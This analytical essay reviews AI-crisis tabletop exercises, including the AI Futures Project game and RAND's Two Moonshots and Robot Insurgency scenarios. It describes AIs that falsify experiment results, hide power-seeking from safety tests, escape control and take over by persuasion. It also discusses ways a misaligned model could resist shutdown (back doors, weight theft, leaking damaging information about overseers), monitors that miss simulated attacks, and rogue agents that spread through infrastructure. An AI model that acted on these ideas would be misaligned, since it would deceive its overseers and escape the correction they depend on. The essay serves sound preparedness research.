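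In the second round, a company researcher finds that the AI has falsified the results of an experiment. The chief executive keeps this quiet because a three-month investigation could use up the company's lead. The president asks the AI for advice about China and gets a good plan that also requires more computing power for the AI. The safety community's player doesn't hear about the experiment until the third round, and then tells the White House. The president wants to shut the system down, but it now runs much of America's cyber defence, and China would still have its own copy. The president has known about the problem for only a few minutes of play, six months after the AI started working on its escape.

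The AI Futures Project reports that most of its first 30 or so sessions ended with superintelligence, but that they otherwise varied a lot. In some, governments did too little and power passed to the leading company. The AI followed human intentions in some games and was misaligned in others. Every game included cyberattacks, China invaded Taiwan in some, and a few escalated to a world war. The group gives no numbers for most of these outcomes, and an exercise that begins with a stolen AI is very likely to include more hacking. Still, it is a warning that governments sometimes did too little even in a game designed around a crisis, since real officials would have many other things to think about.

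How much time a president has also depends on how many companies are close to the lead. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind, so a president who can control OpenBrain has some time to investigate. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and imagines two rivals just one month behind. One month is shorter than a round of the game, so if the president stopped only the leader, another company would overtake it before the next round. Waiting would be even less attractive than in Intelligence Rising, where no team ever delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns. To gain time, the president would have to stop all three companies at once and then deal with China.

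### A cautious America and a cautious China

The group has also tried versions in which one government is much wiser than the designers expect. One participant played in two of these. In the first, the US government was competent and very worried about AI, and it led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible. The pause held and the humans won easily.

In the second version, "Optimal China", it was China that was worried and competent, and it regarded both human extinction and American dominance through AI as unacceptable. The companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and this time the AIs won easily.

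The participant attributed this to leverage. The United States has more computing power and international influence than China. If negotiations fail, it can expect to win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China's prospects without a deal are much worse, so it will accept almost any agreement that gives it a share of the future. In the American-led session, China made a counterproposal but couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support it, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China asks for a pause, it has nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that don't care about the danger.

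Suppose, for illustration, that America has a 90% chance of winning a race, thinks the race carries a risk r of AI takeover, and that a takeover is worth nothing to anyone. Racing is then worth 0.9 × (1 − r) to America. A joint pause that carries a 2% risk of takeover and gives America a share s of the benefits is worth 0.98 × s. If China insists on 30% of the benefits, America gets 70% and prefers the pause only if it puts the race's takeover risk above about 24%. China has a 10% chance of winning the race, so it would do better with a pause that gave it as little as 11% of the benefits.

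A president who thinks the takeover risk is 5% will therefore refuse. China can try to change the president's mind about the risk, or it can improve its own chances in the race. If it could reduce America's chance of winning from 90% to 70%, the same president would accept the deal. But China didn't have enough time to do that. The session started about nine months before superintelligence, and China would have been in a difficult position even if it had put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more aggressively and pushed for a deal earlier.

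The explanation is plausible, but each result comes from a single session. If humans won half of all games in both versions, this pair of results would occur a quarter of the time. The AI's goals may also have mattered. In "Optimal China" it sought power strongly, within some ethical limits, and the companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for outrageous behaviour that this AI would have avoided. A luckier roll might have saved the humans without any change in Chinese strategy. To test the leverage explanation properly, the organisers would need to run both versions several times with the same AI goals.

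Other events in the Chinese version suggest ways a government could lose control without an obvious attack. The participant thought afterwards that an AI could effectively take over through persuasion quite early, before it was superhumanly persuasive, because every important person would need AI advisers to keep up. The AIs used conflicts between people to advance their own goals. An AI that obeyed its specification, the document setting out how it should behave, could also become dangerous if it persuaded people to rewrite that document. During a power struggle at one American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions.

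At one point, conventional missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres. This made Taiwan, the main source of new AI chips, more valuable. For example, if the world's stock of chips equalled 40 months of Taiwanese production, one month's output would add 2.5% to it. If strikes destroyed three-quarters of the stock, the same output would add 10%. An attack meant to slow AI down could therefore increase the reward for seizing Taiwan.

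The American version resembles the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that everything else in the plan depends on the agreement with China. In the story, analysts keep warning that China would continue its research if America slowed down alone, so a wise president proposes joint regulation and China agrees. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a real stress test can't assume the political change that the plan needs. He reports that the plan's authors individually give it a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and that their analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or being badly weakened within ten years. Together, these figures imply roughly a 2 to 8% chance that the plan is adopted and the agreement is still working well a decade later.

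Friedman's objection also applies to the game. When the organisers make the president cautious and competent, they settle the hardest question before play begins. The session is some evidence that such a president could succeed, but it doesn't show how a real one would come to hold those views.

### How the exercises shaped *AI 2027*

About 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people informed *AI 2027*. The writers worked through the story one period at a time, without aiming for a particular conclusion, until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. In the first ending they kept, the race continues. They later added a more hopeful one in which the company slows down. Playing the same months repeatedly with different people is a sensible way to find moves that a small group of writers would miss.

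The exercises risk being circular, because they helped shape the scenario that now sets their starting point and rate of AI progress. The group's views about alignment also influence the odds for dice rolls, and its staff often judge which actions work. If players conclude that superintelligence could arrive within a year and that governments will struggle to respond, they are partly repeating what the designers told them. Tabletop exercises also informed *AI 2040*, so the same assumptions could carry over into the group's policy advice.

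The designers set the speed of the intelligence explosion and script the theft of the weights, so playing the game again adds no evidence for either. The players' choices are more informative because nobody scripts whether a chief executive tells the president about a failed safety test, or whether Brazil supports a Chinese counterproposal. But even these choices depend on who is invited, and some of the same experts are involved in different organisations' work. The AI Futures Project, for example, thanks both Adler and Matt Chessen, a co-author of RAND's first after-action report, for reviewing the text of *AI 2027*. When games run by different organisations produce similar results, this overlap may be part of the reason.

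A reader's objection to the scenario shows how the circularity can work. In the hopeful ending, the company's oversight committee discovers that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned, restricts it, and later shuts it down. The reader asked why Agent-4 hadn't protected itself beforehand, for example by planting a back door in the company's network, letting a competitor steal its weights, or leaking damaging information about committee members. One co-author called this the best objection so far and suggested that some of these moves might be too risky for the AI, but also said that none of them had happened in the group's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. That possibility is serious because an AI that is better than people at strategy would be especially likely to think of moves that human players don't.

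## Judging a claim that AGI has arrived

The AI Futures Project's exercise begins with a superhuman AI coder, and players don't have to judge whether it is real. A real government might have to rely on a company's own account of what its AI can do, and the company might want something in return. Players face this problem in Two Moonshots, one of RAND's "Day After AGI" scenarios.

### Two hours as the president's advisers

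A "Day After AGI" exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. They usually play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group within the US National Security Council that advises the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who runs the meeting. Smith and colleagues describe the role-play as light. The player acting as treasury secretary, for example, represents the Treasury's interests but doesn't have to imitate any past or present secretary.

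The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the organisers specify otherwise, players assume that politics, technology and known security weaknesses are about the same as today. Groups that play the same scenario a year apart therefore start from somewhat different conditions.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news about the crisis. The players ask questions, and the facilitator then leads them through their objectives, their options and the likely consequences. In the second turn, the expert presents a new development, usually one that makes things worse, and the players advise the president again. The facilitator ends by asking the players what they now think of their first decisions. Some sessions add a "backcast", in which players discuss what someone could have done earlier to prevent the crisis or limit the damage, much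 as players did in the 1995 exercises Molander and colleagues ran.

The organisers write the second turn beforehand, so a group that recommends talks with Beijing, for example, never learns how Beijing would have answered. They also write the options that the players' fictional staffs present, so a group may well discuss one mainly because it was on the list.

### Turning notes into three lists

A notetaker records the discussion, including needs that players imply but don't name. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from every run of a scenario and list the key issues, which are the judgements the players' advice depended on. They also make separate lists of the capabilities and the playbooks that players wished the government already had.

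The player acting as commerce secretary might say, "I can't recommend a loan until someone other than the company has tested this model." The analysts could then list whether the company's claim is true as a key issue, a government testing team as a capability, and a plan for getting that team into the company's offices within days as a playbook. Each entry suggests work that a government could do before a crisis. Intelligence agencies, for instance, could use the key issue to decide what they should try to find out.

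The lists show what players wanted, which may differ from what would have helped them. Players don't have to pay for the capabilities they request or show that those capabilities would have changed their advice. Smith and colleagues sensibly propose checking this by giving later groups some of the capabilities that earlier groups wanted and asking them to criticise draft playbooks.

Two Moonshots accounts for six of the 52 runs that Girven had counted by October 2025. RAND has since applied the same method to very different crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus starts a pandemic. The capability players wanted most was better biological surveillance and early warning. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal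 Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption, played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly all of them, players warned of rapid job losses, which could overwhelm existing safety nets.

In the virus exercises, too, the players' advice depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them altogether. The analysts look for such judgements, so they were likely to find some. The content of the judgements is therefore more informative than the fact that they were found.

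### A Chinese programme with a 12-month deadline

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises the six runs. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to pursue a $200 billion "moonshot" programme to achieve AGI within 12 months.

A national crash programme was plausible. In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, had proposed in its *AGI Memo* that the United States organise its own AGI moonshots, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs (SCSP, 2025). The Chinese government might see such a programme much as the players saw the fictional Chinese one.

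The players first had to judge whether the deadline was realistic. A $200 billion budget shows that China's leaders are serious, but not that the money can produce AGI in a year. Spies and satellites might find new data centres, power stations and chip shipments, but would have more trouble finding out whether the researchers' methods will work. Knowing the state of American AI would help, because a Chinese deadline of a year is much easier to believe if the leading American companies privately think they are a year away themselves. This is a good reason for the players' emphasis on understanding the most advanced AI at home and abroad.

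In Girven's slightly different version of the story, China announces the programme. This could matter a lot to a player, because a government might exaggerate in a public announcement to impress rivals or attract researchers. It has less reason to exaggerate in a secret decision, but then the Americans depend on the quality of their source.

Players also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and they saw opportunities to give the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. A large power plant can easily take more than a year to build, so looser energy rules might do little before China's deadline. Data could reach a company in weeks, but China might soon get it too if the company's security were poor.

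### An American company asks for help

In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support. It has crossed a performance threshold that it says represents AGI. The company is reporting and interpreting its own result, and it stands to gain if the government believes it.

The claim could be wrong in several ways. The model might not have performed as well as the company says. It might have done so only because its training included very similar problems. Or the result might be genuine, but meeting the threshold might not amount to AGI. An outside tester with access to the model could investigate the first two possibilities. The third is harder to investigate because there is no agreed definition of AGI.

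A government could avoid part of this difficulty by asking what the system can do instead of whether it is AGI. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Jim Mitre asking about a company whose forthcoming model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Testers could check that fairly directly by comparing the model with excellent programmers on new problems, then using the company's stock of chips to estimate how many copies it could run at once.

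Players in RAND's cyberattack scenario pointed out that most AI talent is in the private sector, so the government might need help from AI companies to analyse a dangerous model. Testing a claim of AGI might require the same help, but those companies would have a stake in the result. The company making the claim would want it confirmed, and competitors with the expertise to check it might want it rejected. But a company that expected a government takeover instead of a loan would have a reason to play down what it had built.

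Even after a model passes a fairly run test, the claim that it is AGI may still be more likely false than true. Suppose the president's advisers think there is a 20% chance that a company's claim is true. They run a test that a real AGI would pass 90% of the time and a lesser system would pass 30% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that the claim is true rises to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 43%.

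With a harder test, which a lesser system would pass only 5% of the time, the same result would raise the chance to 82%. Most of the improvement comes from making the test hard to pass by accident or by training for it, so it matters who writes the questions and whether the company has seen them. A second test would also help, unless the model could pass both for the same wrong reason.

Players wanted the government to build this kind of capacity, but the government would need time to catch up with the companies. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* still described the most advanced AI as exposing the limits of current testing systems and of how the United States governs emerging risks.

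The two turns are also connected, which makes the second claim more important. If the American company has built AGI, AGI is possible with something like today's methods, and China's 12-month deadline looks less far-fetched. If the company is wrong but the government believes it, the government will probably overestimate the Chinese programme too.

### What being first is worth

Advisers who agree that the claim is true may still disagree about what to do, because they have different views of how much being first matters. Players debated how, specifically, American security would suffer if China reached AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would have a lasting advantage, and how it could use that advantage.

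A simplified case shows why this is difficult. An American company reaches AGI three months before its Chinese rival, and AGI makes research three times as fast. By the time the Chinese company reaches AGI, the American one has made progress that would have taken nine months at the old speed. From then on, both move at the same pace. The American company is still three months ahead on the calendar, but the gap between the two systems has tripled.

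The advantage lasts if America can use that larger gap to do something permanent, such as building defences that the Chinese system can't break or disabling the Chinese programme. Otherwise China will have the same capabilities three months later. The lead could disappear suddenly if someone stole the model weights, or grow if the American company had far more chips to run its new researchers on. A test of the model can't settle these questions, because the answers depend on security, computing power and what governments are willing to do.

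Some options could help American AI at the risk of making the relationship with China less stable. How seriously players took these options depended on how large and lasting they thought the advantage of being first would be. RAND has also built a mathematical model of this choice in an AGI race, where each side weighs the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks of speeding up. If leaders act on these perceptions, a false claim to have built AGI could start a race just as a true one could.

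### How much time is left

The players' advice also depended on how long they thought the government had to act, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Suppose two advisers both believe the company's claim. One thinks of AGI as a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. This adviser expects a huge change, but thinks the government might have a year or more because businesses and armies would need time to put the system to use. The other thinks of AGI as a system that will rapidly make itself superhuman, and expects the decisive period to be over in weeks. They could argue about deadlines without realizing that they define AGI differently.

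China's leaders would have to make the same judgements with less information. They couldn't examine the American model, and they might not believe an American assurance that it was less powerful than the company said. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI. Two Moonshots gives that idea some support, because both sides in the scenario can feel that they are running out of time even if neither has a working AGI.

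### Which danger is worse

The players' deepest disagreement was over which outcome to fear most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or acting against China's progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China that would protect people in the longer term.

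The table combines this judgement with the one about being first. It simplifies the players' positions, and few real advisers would fit neatly into one row.

| Is there a lasting advantage in being first? | Greater danger | Advice that tends to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Falling behind China | Speed up American AI, act against China's programme, or both, quickly |
| Yes | AI that threatens humanity | Seek an understanding with China, but worry that China will cheat |
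| No | Falling behind China | Support American companies through normal channels |
| No | AI that threatens humanity | Seek an understanding with China and take the time to negotiate it properly |

The adviser in the second row is in the most uncomfortable position, believing both that racing could be disastrous for everyone and that a country that stopped might lose permanently if the other carried on in secret. This adviser needs an agreement each side can check, which requires the ability to judge China's systems as well as American ones.

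Speeding up American AI development also carries different risks from acting against China's programme. A loan to an American company, access to data, or a faster permit for a power plant would mostly affect the United States. Measures against China could range from tighter limits on chip sales to sabotage, and the strongest might provoke the crisis they were meant to prevent. An adviser who agreed that China was the greater danger could still reasonably support speeding up American development and oppose measures against China.

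The split among players resembled one in Washington. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reported in 2025 that the Trump administration was sceptical that AI itself could end human civilisation, and that current and former White House insiders saw losing the technological lead to China as the bigger danger. Officials with that view would probably start in the first or third row, and evidence about the model might do little to change their minds, so a government with an excellent testing team could still disagree about what to do with the results.

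*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests a way to depend less on these judgements. It recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding a strategic disaster however AI develops, and on keeping as many long-term options as possible, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. In Two Moonshots, such a strategy might favour better security at the company and a reliable line of communication with Beijing, both of which would be useful whether or not the claim was true. But the president would still eventually have to decide whether to give the company the support it has asked for.

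### Skipping the normal checks

Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which Predd and colleagues found would require bypassing the government's traditional processes. Their hurry makes sense if they were right about the advantage. For example, if the company's lead will last three months, and lawyers, budget officials and intelligence agencies take two months to agree on a plan, the government has one month left to use that lead.

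Those processes are slow partly because they are how a government catches its mistakes. Intelligence analysts can question the source of the report about China. Technical experts can discover that the company's model fails on unfamiliar problems. Lawyers may notice that a court would block the plan, and diplomats may expect Beijing to treat it as an attack. Without these processes, the president depends on about a dozen people who have just heard the news.

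A review is worth the delay if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the expected gain lost by waiting. Let q be the probability that the claim is true, G the gain from acting on a true claim, and L the loss from acting on a false one. The delay loses a share d of the gain, and the review catches a share c of false claims. For simplicity, assume the review never rejects a true claim. Acting at once is then worth qG − (1 − q)L on average, and acting after a review is worth q(1 − d)G − (1 − q)(1 − c)L. The review is therefore worthwhile when (1 − q)cL is greater than qdG.

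At the 43% probability from the earlier example, a month-long review that forfeits a quarter of the gain and catches 80% of false claims is worthwhile if the harm from a mistake would exceed roughly a quarter of the gain from success. An adviser who is 90% sure of the claim and thinks a month's delay would forfeit half the gain would skip the same review unless the harm from a mistake would exceed about 5.6 times the gain from success.

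The second adviser may be right, but a review would examine, among other things, the adviser's confidence in the company and in the value of being first. Someone whose confidence in both is misplaced will see the least reason to check. This is a serious weakness in letting the most alarmed people in the room decide how much procedure to skip.

The possible loss from acting on an exaggerated claim also depends on the action. A government can stop lending to a company that turns out to have exaggerated, though it may not get all its money back. It can't undo a cyberattack on Chinese data centres. The case for acting before a review is therefore much stronger for a loan than for sabotage, even if the same claim prompted both.

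Preparation would reduce what a government loses by waiting for a review. Players asked for a framework for dealing with AI companies, and Girven lists credible technical verification and the ability to act quickly among the common themes of the six runs. If the government already had testers with security clearances, a legal right to examine the model and a set of test problems the model had not seen, the review might take a week instead of a month. Assuming that the gain shrinks steadily with time, the confident adviser would then expect to lose an eighth of it instead of half. That adviser would find the review worthwhile if a mistake did more than 1.4 times as much harm as success would do good, so someone who had wanted to skip the checks might now agree to wait.

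## Finding the cause and containing AI that acts on its own

In Two Moonshots, the president's advisers know which company claims to have built AGI and can ask it for proof. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, they face a deadly cyberattack with no known culprit. A week later they learn that AI agents, which pursue tasks without step-by-step human instructions, carried out the attack and are spreading outside anyone's control. Smith and colleagues ran the scenario with four groups over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Players in every group wanted to know the cause quickly, and many doubted that the government could contain the agents.

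### Two briefings, a week apart

The first turn takes place in late 2025 or early 2026. A cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks worldwide. The advisers have to consider military options against states that may be involved, and whether to shut down digital systems in case AI agents are responsible.

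In the second turn, the agencies confirm that autonomous AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and started taking control of factories. They are damaging economies, armed forces and society, and nobody knows their motives.

RAND wanted one scenario to cover both a massive AI-enabled cyberattack and a loss of control over AI, and it chose to emphasise the second risk. The cause of the attack was therefore a loss of control in every run. Players who blamed China in the first turn were always wrong, and none experienced asking Beijing for help and then learning that it was the attacker.

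The four groups were quite different from each other. In the table, "principals" are the most senior officials.

| Players | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
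| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government at these levels, and 11 of those were in the fourth group. Most of the third group were junior analysts. When all four groups wanted the same thing, the preference wasn't peculiar to officials or researchers, but it may have come from the briefing and options, which the organisers changed only slightly between runs.

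The officials came from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. The Department of Homeland Security, which helps protect power grids and water systems, isn't on RAND's list. Its absence may be one reason players found it hard to say which infrastructure was most at risk.

### Responses that exclude each other

Attribution, working out who or what caused an attack, mattered so much because each suspect required a different response. The first three columns below summarise what players said, and the last adds the possible consequences of a mistake.

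| Suspected cause | Response players favoured | China's part in it | If the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent | The United States confronts a country whose help it needs |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member | The coalition may include the attacker, or AI agents may spread while it forms |
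| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks everywhere, fast | Essential partner | The United States may reveal its weaknesses to the attacker |

A government can't sensibly mobilise against a rival while working with it against the AI agents. If American forces moved towards Taiwan, Chinese commanders would notice and prepare for a fight, whatever American diplomats were telling them. Joint action against the agents would require each country to tell the other which of its networks the agents had entered and how. That information would also show the other country how to attack those networks, and no government would give it to a country that was mobilising against it.

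Acting against the most likely culprit may be a mistake. Suppose the advisers think there is a 50% chance that China was responsible, a 30% chance that a rogue AI was, and a 20% chance that terrorists were. China is the leading suspect, but there is a 50% chance that someone else was responsible and the right response needs China's help. If confronting an innocent China would do three times as much harm as cooperating with a guilty one, the advisers should be more than 75% sure of China's guilt before they recommend mobilising.

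Starting with talks has an advantage because a government can still mobilise a few days later, whereas asking for help after mobilising is much harder. But a few days may be too long if another attack is coming. All four groups worried about this, and players said that not knowing whether one was coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and more preventive action, even if that action was disruptive. This made it harder to wait until they knew what had caused the first attack.

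After learning that AI agents had carried out the attack, players still wanted to know where the agents came from, who owned them, and whether the attack was deliberate. A Chinese laboratory might have lost control of its own system, or a terrorist group might have released a stolen one. The agents might also have come from an American company, in which case the United States would be asking for help with a problem it had caused. If the attacks had also hit China, its leaders would be considering the same possibilities, with the United States as the first suspect.

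### Measures that suit any cause

Players also looked for what they considered "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They identified three:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communication systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

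These are sensible, but calling them "no-regret" is a little generous, because a false alarm could disrupt hospitals and banks that depend on the isolated data centre. If technicians isolate it by cutting the network connections but leave the machines running, investigators can still examine the machines' memory, which might help with attribution. Switching the machines off would erase much of that evidence.

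Defensive work can also take longer than a crisis allows. Replacing the control systems at water plants could take months or years, and the players had a week. Many of them recognised this and emphasised what the government should build before a crisis more than what it could do during one.

Players also asked for flexible ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. This is harder to do without knowing the cause. Extra warships near Taiwan might discourage an opportunist, but Beijing could easily mistake them for preparations to attack, just when Washington needed its cooperation.

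### Switching off some machines and not others

Players in every group wanted to shut down the machines that the agents might have infected, but every group also questioned whether the government could do this on a large scale. The players didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, and switching everything off could do more damage than the attack. For example, stopping every computer-controlled water pump to keep the agents out would also cut off the water supply.

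Players started with the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. But a sector such as energy contains a huge number of facilities, so they couldn't tell from the list which ones to take offline first. They wanted more detail on this, and estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society.

A more selective shutdown would require the government to know what machines were in use and to have arrangements with the companies behind them. The machines might also need shutdown switches and manual controls. Two groups discussed such switches in a backcast and raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that can stop every delivery robot in a city would be a valuable target for an attacker, and a government could abuse it. Some players thought the switches would have to be physical, since the agents might disable one that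 relied on software. Shutting down thousands of machines with physical switches would be slow, though, if someone had to walk up to each one.

Even a thorough shutdown may only delay the agents. Suppose they control 1,000 machines and double that number every day. A shutdown that finds 90% of the machines leaves 100, and the agents are back to 1,000 in just over three days. Finding 99% leaves ten, which delays them by less than a week. To stop the spread, somebody also has to find and close the weakness that lets the agents in. Players wanted attacks to be analyzed rapidly, and this is a good argument for doing so. Without that analysis, the government would be shutting down the same machines again and again.

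By the second turn, all four groups thought the agents had probably compromised critical infrastructure heavily, perhaps beyond easy recovery. They wanted backup systems for finance, food, health care and other essential services, which would have to be out of the agents' reach. A copy on the same network might already contain the agents, and so might any copy made after they arrived. The agents had been active for at least a week before anyone identified them, so even a recent backup that seemed healthy would be suspect.

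Every group also recommended responses that involved large-scale coordination with companies, other countries and civil society. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the world's telecommunications, so the government would need a separate, trusted way to communicate. It is worrying that the other three missed this, because a plan to isolate hundreds of data centres would fail if the instructions never arrived or if the agents could forge them.

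All this would be easier if somebody noticed the agents earlier. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may not work once an AI has gained control of significant resources. They also found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, officials might argue about whether they have an emergency during the days when a response would help most, and those days have already passed by the second turn of Robot Insurgency.

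### Counterattacking

In the second turn, players in all four groups wanted to attack the agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the account of the exercises, later examined the more extreme options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) and concluded that none was likely to be reliable.

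An electromagnetic pulse of this kind would come from a nuclear warhead exploding high above the Earth. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The military would have to space out the explosions because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses. A building with metal siding and no windows would reduce the field inside by a factor of ten, and large data centres may well have similar protection. The pulses could therefore cripple the power grid that people need while leaving some of the AI agents' computers intact. Other nuclear powers might also mistake them for the start of a nuclear attack.

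Shutting down the internet seems less drastic but would be difficult. One approach is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, whereas people rely on the names, so the shutdown might disrupt people more than AI agents.

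Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks meet, and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Any of these methods would at best contain the agents, and people would then have to coordinate removing them without the internet.

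The remaining option is to release other AI programs against the agents. Some could compete with them for computing power, while others could hunt them down and delete them. Vermeer thinks this is relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative. A hunter with enough freedom to beat a rogue AI might be hard to control, but strict limits might cause it to lose. Its main advantage would be computing power, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI might have to steal capacity a little at a time.

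Vermeer considered only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach. The results therefore count against the players' most extreme idea but not their mildest. If the government knows which data centres the agents are using, Vermeer expects that something like cutting the power would be better than a pulse.

In every group, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI-enabled defences. They wanted a playbook for continuing AI research and development during a cyberattack. This partly conflicts with isolating data centres, since the defensive AI would need data centres too. Before a crisis, the government could decide which ones it would try to keep running and how to check that the agents weren't already inside.

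### Depending on companies

The government does not have the power to do much of what players wanted. It has a limited view of what an AI agent is doing on a private network, so it would need information from the network's owner or operator. Only the makers and operators of robots might know how to stop them safely, and many of the robots come from abroad. Players also wanted to capture copies of the agents and study them quickly, but the government would need the AI companies' experts to do this. Some players suggested building a team inside the government, and others suggested a standing partnership with the companies.

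A partnership would be quicker to set up, but one of the partners might have built the agents. That company would understand them best, but it would also have reasons to play down its responsibility, and its evidence could determine whether the president blamed a domestic accident or a foreign attack. Agreeing in advance to work with several competing companies would reduce this risk.

The companies' own tools for stopping AI might not help much either. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine wouldn't stop them. At OpenAI, an automated monitor reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. This is fast, but OpenAI couldn't read the agent's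 reasoning if a copy were running on somebody else's machines. Monitoring is imperfect even on a company's own systems. In ten trials with 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time.

Axios also describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licences could, in principle, stop agents wherever they had gone. But this would work only if every country with access to advanced chips made sure all those chips had this feature, and if the agents couldn't get around it. It would also do little to stop agents that could run on ordinary computers.

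### What civilians should do

Two groups discussed how the public would react. In the first turn, they mainly wanted to prevent a panic that would interfere with the government's response. By the second, they were thinking about people taking action against the agents.

Players disagreed about whether to encourage this. Some thought the threat was so large that the government might need something like wartime civil defence, with civilians perhaps even destroying machines that could be dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment essential for ending the crisis and make the damage worse. The two sides did not reach a consensus, but both agreed that the government would need to communicate well whatever it decided.

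The disagreement might be smaller if the advice were more specific. Asking people to unplug their own household robots is much less risky than asking them to smash delivery drones, and neither requires anyone to go near a power station. But giving specific advice requires knowing which machines the agents can use, and the players didn't know that. The advice also has to reach people through calls and broadcasts, which the agents may be able to imitate.

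### An opponent with unknown motives

The agents in the second turn never communicate, but players still had to judge the agents' goals. They asked for a better understanding of what might motivate a rogue AI and how to talk to one. Unlike in the AI Futures Project's exercise, nobody plays the AI, so players could not find out whether the agents wanted something that humans could offer or would respond to a threat.

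The decision to counterattack depends partly on the agents' goal. An early attack might save many lives if the agents are trying to destroy the government, but if they are following a badly written instruction and using factories as a means to an end, it might give them a reason to disable the people trying to stop them. All four groups wanted to attack anyway. They may have been right, since agents that seize factories and spread through military systems are dangerous whatever their goal, but the scenario couldn't show whether restraint would have worked better.

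Players also suggested that the government write rules of engagement for this kind of opponent. The rules could be based on what the agents do instead of what they want. For instance, the government could decide beforehand to isolate any data centre from which agents were taking over industrial equipment, and to consider more destructive measures only if isolation failed. Officials could then act in the first few hours without having to agree on the AI's motives.

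### A line to Beijing

In the second turn, every group said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. Players thought that setting up a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI before any crisis would help, because both sides would already be familiar with the threat and have a way to coordinate. Vermeer gives another reason to talk early: without credible communication, other governments could mistake an extreme measure against an AI for an attack on them.

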